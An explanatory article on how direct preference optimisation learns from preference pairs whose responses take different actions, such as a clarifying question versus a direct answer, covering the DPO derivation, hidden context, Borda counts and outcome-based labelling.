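# Direct preference optimisation when the paired responses take different actions

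## Preference pairs, actions and ambiguous requests

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers usually apply it late in training, when the model can already follow instructions, to bring its responses closer to what people would choose. Many use it because it is simple. It does not need a second model to score responses, and the model does not have to generate new responses during training.

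Direct preference optimisation does not require the two responses in a pair to attempt the same thing. They can be two summaries of one article, the first clearer than the second. They can also take different actions. When a request is ambiguous, one response can ask the user what they meant while the other picks a meaning and answers. It is much harder to say what a model learns from comparing responses that differ in this way.

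### From token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The same numbers give the probability of any complete response y to a prompt x, whether or not the model ever wrote it:

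P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. In practice people add the logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, which here gives −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Another token can never raise the total, so long responses tend to have far lower probabilities than short ones. Even a good paragraph may have a probability with dozens of zeros after the decimal point.

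A pretrained language model mostly just continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss excludes the prompt tokens. Each example raises the probability of one response without showing the model a response to avoid.

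A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled winning and the other losing. According to Lambert, the intuition behind collecting pairs is that it is far easier, for both people and models, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Traditionally, a human annotator reads two responses and picks one, sometimes on a scale of up to eight steps, which developers usually reduce to a winner and a loser. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now use a model as the judge. UltraFeedback, the first prominent one, uses ratings from GPT-4.

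Other builders don't use a judge. For Olmo 3, an open model, the developers took winners from a model with 32 billion parameters and losers from one in the same family with 0.6 billion. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT for signs that the user was dissatisfied. In one version of the resulting dataset, the loser was the reply that had dissatisfied the user, and GPT-4 wrote the winner, guided by a summary of what the user had wanted.

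Whatever its source, the label records only which of the two responses was judged better. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, or both right. The training run receives the label without the reason for it. An annotator may have preferred the winner for its accuracy, for its tone, or because it asked a question where the other response acted without asking.

### Four responses to one question

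Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, illustrate ambiguity with a small financial table. It has one row for lease receivables, one for loan receivables, and a column for each of three regions. In the Americas column the figures are 3,419 and 6,726, with no unit. A user asks for "the recorded investment for Americas". Both rows are recorded investments, so the user might want either figure or both. Chen and colleagues also allow that the user might want the average, 5,072.5.

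The first three of the four responses below are reworded from an example by Chen and colleagues. The fourth, the poor question, is not in their example.

| Name | Response | Action | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess | "3,419." | Answer | Right if the user meant leases, wrong if they meant loans, and silent about the assumption |
| The two-figure answer | "Lease receivables were 3,419 and loan receivables were 6,726." | Answer | Accurate, but perhaps more than the user wanted |
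| The good question | "Do you mean lease receivables or loan receivables?" | Ask | Names the two likeliest readings, so that one word from the user settles it |
| The poor question | "Could you give me more details?" | Ask | Leaves the user to work out what was unclear |

An *action* is what a response does in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question, answering, calling a tool or declining. *Execution* is how well the response carries out the action it takes. Chen and colleagues use "action" in much this way, for the intent behind an utterance, and their experiments allow only two: clarify and answer. (Readers who know reinforcement learning should be careful here. Lambert, following the custom of that field, applies the word to the entire response, wording included.)

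A *clarifying question* is a question the model asks to find out which reading of a request the user meant. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes clarification from follow-up by purpose. Clarification concerns what someone has already said, while a follow-up takes the conversation further. For example, "Which receivables?" is a clarifying question, but "Are you comparing the Americas with other regions?" is a follow-up, at least if the model already knows which figure to give.

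Older dialogue systems typically had one module to decide whether to ask a question and another to write the sentence, according to the summary of earlier research in *Learning to clarify* (Chen and Sun, 2025). A language model used on its own has only token probabilities, so its probability of asking is the sum of the probabilities of all the questions it might write. This sum can be large even if each wording is very unlikely. For example, a thousand wordings with a probability of 0.0003 each add up to 0.3. A preference pair in which one response is a question contains just one of those wordings.

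The four responses make six possible preference pairs. In a *same-action pair*, both responses take the same action and differ only in execution, as when the good question is the winner and the poor question is the loser. In a *different-action pair*, the responses take different actions, as when the good question is the winner and the guess is the loser. Both terms are coined here for convenience and are not standard in the literature.

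The same-action pair favours naming the two rows if the model asks about this table. It provides no direct evidence on whether the model should ask, since neither response answers the request.

The different-action pair does bear on that, but its label records only that one particular question was preferred to one particular answer. Asking may have been the right thing to do, or 3,419 may just have been a bad answer, in which case an annotator might have preferred the two-figure answer to the question. The same ambiguity arises when the two-figure answer is preferred to the poor question. An annotator who thinks the model should never have asked would give that pair the same label as one who wanted a sharper question.

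Whether a pair counts as same-action or different-action also depends on how finely one divides up actions. The table above groups the guess with the two-figure answer because both are answers. Chen and colleagues treat them as separate failings, criticising the guess for resting on an unsupported assumption and the two-figure answer for "overhedging", which risks overwhelming the user with information. One could reasonably call committing to one reading and covering every reading different actions, which would make those two responses a different-action pair. For most questions about ambiguous requests, the division that matters is between asking and answering. But anyone counting different-action pairs has to decide first how to divide up actions, and the count depends heavily on that decision.

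### How common different-action pairs are

Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) made such a count in *AMULET*, more or less in passing. They wanted to make language models more accurate judges of long conversations, and suspected that labelling each turn with its dialogue acts would help. A dialogue act is the linguists' term for the function an utterance performs, such as asking, promising, apologising or thanking. They took preference data in which the user had spoken at least four times, had GPT-4o label every turn and both candidate final responses, and checked whether the preferred and rejected responses had the same acts.

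They used three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, where human annotators chose the winners; Nectar, which builds on the Anthropic conversations; and WildFeedback.

| Dataset | Pairs analysed | Winner and loser have different dialogue acts | They differ even in the broad type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, training part | 8,180 | 77% | 35% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, test part | 460 | 77% | 37% |
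| Nectar | 6,508 | 59% | 27% |
| WildFeedback | 4,514 | 36% | 17% |

On this evidence, a developer who trains on ordinary conversational preference data should expect the two responses to take different actions in a good share of the pairs. WildFeedback's lower figure makes some sense, because Shi and colleagues built its pairs from two attempts to fulfil the same request, with the second as the preferred response.

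These counts include every pair whose responses differ in dialogue act, not only pairs in which one response asks and the other answers. The scheme has more than forty functions, and a response's dialogue act is the full combination of those it performs. Two responses that give the same answer count as different if one opens with an apology. In one example from Ramnath and colleagues, a user has found a baby bird and asks what to do next. One response tells them to look out of the window and report what they see; the other tells them to open a link. GPT-4o labelled the first as an instruction plus a question and the second as an instruction, so the pair counts as different, even though both responses mainly tell the user to do something. Another of their examples is much closer to the case of the receivables. A parent is teaching children to meditate and asks for other ideas because the children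 are fidgeting. One response suggests letting them fidget, while the other asks the parent what works for them. Both kinds of pair can count towards the 77%.

The last column of the table doesn't work as a cautious lower estimate either. It ignores fine distinctions, but its broad types are categories such as "task", "feedback" and "social obligations", and questions and answers about the user's task both fall under "task". The good question and the guess would therefore count as the same broad type. The first measure is too fine for the purpose at hand, and the second misses the relevant difference between asking about the task and answering.

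The labels are also noisy. Ramnath and colleagues ran the labelling twice, swapping the order of the two final responses the second time, and the functions that GPT-4o assigned changed for 25% to 29% of turns, depending on the dataset. When they checked 194 turns by hand, they judged 84% of the labels correct, and the most common error was a missing function. Such errors can inflate the count because two responses with the same acts look different if GPT-4o labels the apology in one and misses it in the other. Noise could plausibly account for a fair part of WildFeedback's 36%, but it is harder to explain 77% this way.

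Shaikh and colleagues offer a cruder but more direct measure for UltraFeedback. They found questions of any kind in 13.77% of the winning responses and 18.35% of the losing ones. Since every pair has one winner and one loser, only the loser contains a question in at least 4.6% of pairs, and exactly one of the two responses contains a question in at most 32%. Many of those questions will be pleasantries such as "anything else?", so the share of pairs that set a real clarifying question against an answer is probably well below 32% and could be quite small. Still, questions are more common in the losing responses, and a developer who trains on such a dataset trains on those pairs too.

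DPO applies the same loss to every pair, whether the good question is paired with the poor question or with the guess. The loss has no term for the action each response takes. This raises the question of what a model learns from a pair whose responses take different actions.

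## How direct preference optimisation learns from a pair

DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model on preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce responses that score higher. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single round of training on the pairs can replace both stages. The derivation is short and shows where DPO's assumptions enter.

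### From scores to preferences

The derivation starts with a model of how annotators choose. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), which is higher for better responses. Nobody observes these scores, only which response won. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a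 complicated process, useful mainly because it leads to a simple loss.

### The best policy under a penalty

In RLHF, developers train the language model to increase its score from the reward model, but they add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. They do this because a reward model is only reliable for responses like those it was trained on, and a language model trained too hard to maximise the score can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

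The literature calls the language model a policy and writes π(y | x) for the probability it gives to response y. With π_ref for the reference model, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

over the prompts in the dataset and the responses that π itself generates. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

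This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into a minimisation, of the average of

log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The expression under π(y | x) would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. In general it doesn't, so one divides it by its total, which Rafailov and colleagues write as Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

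The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π_opt, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by its score.

A smaller β lets the best policy move further from the reference model. Suppose only two responses to the question about receivables were possible, and the reference model gave the guess a probability of 0.8 and the good question 0.2. If the good question scores one point more than the guess, the best policy asks it 40% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1.

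### How the normalising term disappears

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every response the model could possibly write. That makes the formula nearly useless as a recipe for π_opt. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

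The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. The probability that the winning response y_w beats the losing response y_l can therefore be written using only probabilities that language models compute.

The best policy is still unknown. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place (θ stands for the model's parameters) and adjusts θ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For one pair, the loss is

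L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an *implicit reward*, the score that DPO assigns to a response: β times the log of its probability under the trained model divided by that under the reference model. The difference between them is the *margin*. A program needs just four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under each of the two models.

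When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at its best setting.

### The gradient and one update

The gradient gives the direction in which training moves the parameters. For one pair, with the margin written as m, it is

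∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Each training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the update scales with σ(−m), which is the probability, under the trained model's implicit rewards, that the loser is preferred to the winner. Pairs with a low or negative margin therefore get large updates, and pairs with a high margin get small ones. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. When they raised winners and lowered losers without it, the model for the summarisation task wrote the word "when" over and over.

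Suppose the good question is the winner, the guess is the loser, and β is 0.1. The reference model gives the question a log-probability of −20 and the guess −12. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero at first. An update then changes the log-probabilities to −19 for the question and −13 for the guess.

| | Good question (winner) | Guess (loser) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −12 |
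| Log-probability, trained model | −19 | −13 |
| Change | +1 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2, so the predicted probability that the question is preferred to the guess is σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. The loss is −log 0.55 ≈ 0.598, and the weight on the next gradient is σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45.

A common measure called reward accuracy counts a pair as correct when the winner has the higher implicit reward. By that measure the trained model already gets this pair right. But its log-probability for the guess is still 6 higher than for the question, which makes the guess e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. The two strings become equally likely only when training has closed the whole gap of 8:

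| Lead of the guess in log-probability | How many times likelier the guess is | Margin | Predicted preference for the question | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (before training) | about 3,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 6 (after the update) | about 400 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |

### Movement away from the reference model

The loss measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, not which response the model will give. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin means only that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is higher than it was in the reference model. The winner may still be less likely than the loser, and its probability may even have fallen, which researchers call likelihood displacement. If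 the update had taken the two log-probabilities to −21 and −15, the margin and the loss would have been the same.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss must go before the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. If the loser's log-probability under the reference model exceeds the winner's by c, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or below. With β at 0.1, a gap of 8 requires the loss of 0.371 shown in the table, and a gap of 50 would require 0.007.

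They also derived where perfect training would end up. If a share α of annotators prefer the winner, and Bradley-Terry holds, then at the optimum

π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

If 60% of annotators prefer the question to the guess, the ideal result of DPO still makes the guess about 50 times as likely as the question. The question becomes the more likely response only if more than 69% prefer it, or more than 98% if β were 0.5. So even an ideally trained model will not necessarily ask when most annotators prefer asking.

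Most datasets have a single label per pair, which in this formula is equivalent to unanimous agreement. The ideal ratio is then infinite, so the loss keeps falling as long as the margin grows, and the ratio the model reaches depends on when the developer stops training.

In practice, training usually stops well before DPO has corrected most of the pairs in which the reference model gave the loser the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's preference data, and report that for one of them, Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs when validation loss was lowest. They also tested finished models, including Zephyr-7B-DPO, which gave the winner the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would typically have reached 99%. Length explains part of this gap, since winners are often longer and long strings have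 low probabilities, but correcting for length raised the figure to only 54%.

These numbers do not mean that DPO failed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they found that late in training it rose while the model's responses got worse. If the pair is two summaries and one is clearer, the developer wants the model to write more clearly in general, and it hardly matters which of the two strings is more likely. It matters more when one response asks and the other answers, because a model that has moved towards asking may still answer nearly every time. Even then, the two strings are at best a rough guide to how often the model will ask, since it can ask in thousands of other wordings.

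Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use the term "undesirable solution space" for the position the model is in after the example update, where it has moved towards the winner but still favours the loser. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if RLHF's optimum favours the winner in every pair. This seems too strong. When the reference model leans far enough towards the loser, RLHF's optimum favours the loser too, as they acknowledge. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a sufficiently flexible model, DPO has that same optimum. Both methods share the penalty, so any objection to where it leaves the model applies to both.

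Their practical point is better. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the updates become small before they have overcome a large initial lean towards the rejected response. The effect is modest for the question and the guess, where the weight is still 0.31 when the two become equally likely. With an initial gap of 50, it would be 0.007 at that point, and training would have almost stopped. Yang and colleagues propose requiring a larger margin, with the increase depending on the reference model's probabilities. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, this raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 28.9% with ordinary DPO to 32.6%.

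### Reading the loss token by token

The derivation treats a response as a single unit, although the model writes it one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again with every token as a separate decision. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is a sum as well, and each token contributes

β log[ π_θ(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ]

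They proved that under the best policy this contribution equals the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. The value of an unfinished response is roughly the reward the best policy would get from there on average, with the penalty included. So the first word of a clarifying question can get credit for where the question leads, even though the annotator judged only the finished response.

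Limited evidence suggests that trained models divide up the credit this way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. In a model trained with DPO, the tokens containing these errors had low implicit rewards, while the rewards for the rest of the summary changed little. They describe this result as qualitative and say it needs larger studies.

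Within one update, the signal is much less specific, because the same factor, β σ(−m), multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses. In "Do you mean lease receivables or loan receivables?", the opening words commit the model to asking, and the later ones make it a good question. The loss has no separate weight for the words that determine the action. The model needs many pairs to learn whether the response was preferred for asking or for its wording.

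### What the derivation assumes

The argument assumes that each response has one score, that the labels reflect those scores, that both responses share a prompt, and that the data cover the responses the model may produce. It also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

Giving each response a single score limits which preferences the scores can represent. Wills and colleagues state the exact condition in terms of log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the chance that one response beats another. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first must add up to zero. Circular preferences break this rule, but preferences with a sensible order can break it too. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the good question to the guess, and 60% prefer the guess to the poor question. Under Bradley-Terry,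 78% must then prefer the good question to the poor one. If the real figure is 95%, perhaps because two questions are easier to compare than a question and an answer, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, however large the model is.

However, only one step of the derivation needs Bradley-Terry. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula for the score in terms of the policy follows from the penalised objective alone. They replaced Bradley-Terry with two existing models that allow ties and kept the rest of the derivation.

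Ties matter because DPO treats every label as a clear win. When Chen, Yang and colleagues added pairs of nearly equal quality to ordinary DPO training, translations and summaries got worse and the trained models stayed closer to the reference model. The formula for the optimum may explain why, because when annotators split evenly, α / (1 − α) is 1 and the ideal model keeps the reference model's ratio unchanged. But annotators can split evenly without each being indifferent. Half may have had lease receivables in mind and the other half loans. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO assumes annotators have uniform preferences.

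The label also depends on who judges. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. Human annotators had chosen a reply in the original dataset that asked what the user wanted to write about. The DPO model first wrote a paragraph on the movement, which called African Americans the dominant ethnic group of the time, and then asked what kind of essay the user wanted. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's reply more helpful. The annotators had compared the question with a different response, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other. But a model trained on GPT-4's labels might well have learned to ask less.

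Z(x) cancels because both responses share the same prompt. This holds when one response asks a question and the other answers the request, as long as the pair ends there. If the loss also covers what the model writes after a user's reply, Z(x) is no longer guaranteed to cancel.

Coverage matters because the loss has no term for responses that appear in no pair, so their probabilities can drift. If a dataset pairs the good question with the guess and never includes the two-figure answer, training may make that answer more or less common without changing the loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy might produce. Reinforcement learning needs less coverage, because it samples from the model during training and can apply the penalty to whatever the model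 currently produces. Song and colleagues also show that drift can lead DPO to good responses that the dataset lacks.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a small case in which DPO makes a model worse because the model is not flexible enough. Three responses have scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. Most of the pairs compare the first response with the third. DPO correctly makes the first response more likely, but this makes the second, the best response, less likely, and the average score falls below the reference model's. This happens even though all the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the supply of them is unlimited. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so changing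 the probability of one response always changes others.

The derivation of DPO does not require the two responses to take the same action, so a different-action pair is a valid input. If the model learns the wrong preference from such a pair, one of the derivation's assumptions does not hold. The assumption about labels is an obvious candidate, because the value of a clarifying question depends on a reply that the annotator has not seen.

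## Labelling a pair when the request is ambiguous

An annotator who sees only the conversation so far can judge which of two summaries is better. Comparing a good clarifying question with a guess is harder, because only the guess gives the user anything yet. The annotator sees "3,419.", which looks like a finished answer, so the question seems like a delay.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this way of labelling is why language models ask so few questions. In May 2024 they asked several chatbots who the highest-paid football player was, and none asked which sport they meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, who plays American football.

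Automated judges can show the same bias. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One response supplies code at once, but the code also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user had not requested. The other response first asks what the user needs. A language model that rated the two for helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong for this user. Wu and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration, but thousands of such labels would probably teach a model to guess.

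### One score for users who mean different things

Even an annotator who could foresee the rest of the conversation would know only what that one user wanted. Some users who type the same request mean leases and others mean loans, so the training data contain conflicting labels for the same prompt.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. When the request is ambiguous, the hidden context is what the user meant. They write u(a, z) for the value of response a when the hidden context is z. The chance that a beats b, written p(a, b), is then the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

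A model trained on such data has to give each response one score, whatever the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it orders the responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from the theory of voting:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b)

where N is the number of responses. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the set. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a model free to assign any scores.

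The reason is short. Write s(a) for the learned score. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives

Σ_b σ( s(a) − s(b) ) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually had. The left side rises with s(a), so a response with more wins must have a higher score. DPO fits its implicit rewards with the same loss, so under the same assumptions those rewards also rank responses by Borda count.

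Suppose 60% of users who ask about the recorded investment mean leases and 40% mean loans. Getting the right figure at once is worth 1 to a user, a wrong figure is worth 0, and the good question is worth 0.9, because it nearly always leads to the right figure but takes another turn.

| Response | Value to lease users (60%) | Value to loan users (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
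| "3,419." | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| "6,726." | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The good question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The question has by far the highest average value, but the lease figure has the highest Borda count. If the model asked, lease users would lose only 0.1 and loan users would gain 0.9, but a comparison records which response someone preferred and not by how much. So the majority's slight preference outweighs the minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with higher stakes. A college admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, and the students who need it lose a great deal.

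Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count does give the same order as the average when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every response. But that condition is unlikely to hold when one response asks a question and the other guesses, because the value of the guess swings between 0 and 1 depending on what the user meant, while the value of the question hardly changes.

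The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the set. Adding two figures from the wrong columns of the table, which no user wants, raises the question's Borda count to 0.70 and the lease figure's to 0.66. The question is now ahead, although no user's preferences have changed. It gains more because every user prefers it to the new figures, while only lease users prefer the lease figure to them and loan users rank it equal to them. A real preference dataset is a haphazard sample of possible pairs, so builders can shift a model towards asking or answering just by choosing which responses to compare.

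Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without indicating which half each pair came from. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Using a pessimistic score, taken from the bottom of the spread, reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The same method would lower the score of the guess, which is worthless to 40% of users. But DPO has no separate reward model to apply it to, and the more direct remedy is to change what the labels measure.

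### Reward so far and the value of a choice

Reinforcement learning has terms for the problem with the annotator's view. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two accounts of what people compare when they state a preference. In the first, people compare the total reward each stretch of behaviour has earned so far, which the paper calls its partial return. In the second, they judge how good the choices were, given where they lead.

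The second account needs two definitions. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the total if it first makes choice a and then continues as well as possible. The *advantage* of the choice is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It is zero for the best choice and negative for any other. Its negative is the *regret*. For a pair of single responses, the two accounts predict

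- from reward so far: P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )
- from the value of the choice: P(a beats b) = σ( A(s, a) − A(s, b) )

Let the reward be 1 for the right final figure and 0 otherwise. The guess earns 0.6 on average. The question earns nothing immediately, but leads to the right figure 90% of the time. A labeller who compares the reward earned so far, 0.6 for the guess and 0 for the question, prefers the guess with probability 0.65. If the labeller instead compares the advantages of the two actions, −0.3 for the guess and 0 for the question, they prefer the question with probability 0.57.

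*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) illustrates the difference between reward and progress with two attempts to reach a goal. Neither reaches it, but one moves closer and the other moves away. Both have earned the same reward so far, yet nobody would rate them equally. A clarifying question, like the first attempt, makes progress without reaching the goal.

People seem to judge in the second way at least some of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) reports that regret fitted human preferences better than partial return did. It also proves that preferences based on regret contain enough information to identify the best policies, while preferences based on partial return may not.

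This matters for chat because developers commonly learn a score for single responses and then train the model to maximise it one turn at a time, as if each conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has justified this, but they also show that it does no harm if the scores are really advantages. An advantage already includes the effect on later turns, so the response with the highest score is the best choice for the whole conversation.

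DPO can also learn to ask for clarification from single responses, without any change to its loss, provided the labels reflect the value of asking. Hejna and colleagues start from a standard result for policies rewarded for staying random, that the advantage of a choice equals a constant times the log of its probability under the best policy. When a reference model is added, the advantage becomes β log(π/π_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward.

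Knox co-wrote all these papers and also the one in which Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators overlook the value of a question. The two positions are compatible. Much of the work on regret used small grid worlds, where annotators can see the goal and the route. An annotator of chat responses has to imagine the user's reply and the model's next answer, and may reasonably doubt that the answer would be any good.

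### Four rules for the same pair

A developer who wants labels to reflect outcomes still has to decide how to combine the outcomes for different users. Suppose the pair is the guess of 3,419 and the good question, and 60% of users mean leases. Suppose also that q, the model's accuracy once a user has replied, is 0.9 for everyone.

If users judge each response immediately by whether it matches what they meant, lease users pick the guess and loan users pick the question, so 60% of the labels favour the guess. On these labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the guess's implicit reward exceeds the question's by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With β at 0.1, reaching that gap multiplies the guess's probability relative to the question's by about 58. If the guess was 3,000 times as likely as the question under the reference model, it would be about 170,000 times as likely under the ideal DPO model.

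The guess satisfies 60% of users and the question satisfies a share q, so ranking by final success gives the opposite label, preferring the question, whenever q is above 0.6. A model that often answers badly even after a clarification might not reach that threshold.

Whether a vote on final outcomes gives the same result as the average depends on how ties are counted. Most lease users are tied, because they get the right figure from either response. If ties go to the guess, to spare people needless questions, every lease user votes for the guess, and so do the loan users who get the right figure from neither response.

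| Rule | For the guess | For the question | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user judges the response at once | 60% | 40% | Guess |
| Average final success | 0.60 | 0.90 | Question |
| Each user votes on the final outcome, ties go to the answer | 64% | 36% | Guess |
| Each user votes on the final outcome, ties do not count | 6% | 36% | Question |

The third rule picks the guess even when q is 1 and the question works for every user. Breaking ties in favour of answering is sensible, but the developer has to do it after averaging over users, not within each user's vote.

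Averaging has its own drawback, because a narrow win of 0.61 to 0.60 gets the same label as a win of 1.00 to 0.60.

### Labels from simulated replies

Zhang and colleagues implemented ranking by final success. They call the resulting labels double-turn preferences because each label depends on the model's second turn as well as its first. People could supply these labels by answering the model's question and then judging its final answer, but in the experiments language models simulated the users.

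The method needs requests for which several acceptable answers are on record. Zhang and colleagues used NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries that up to five people had each answered from Wikipedia, and AmbigQA, which adds the answers to other readings of some of those queries. Each distinct answer stands for one user who wanted it. For every request the procedure is:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions. If the aim is to teach it when to ask, a direct answer joins them as a seventh candidate.
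2. For each question and each user, a simulator that knows which answer this user wants writes the user's reply.
3. A second model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
4. Each question's score is the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies as it stands.
5. The scores determine the winner and loser of each pair. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

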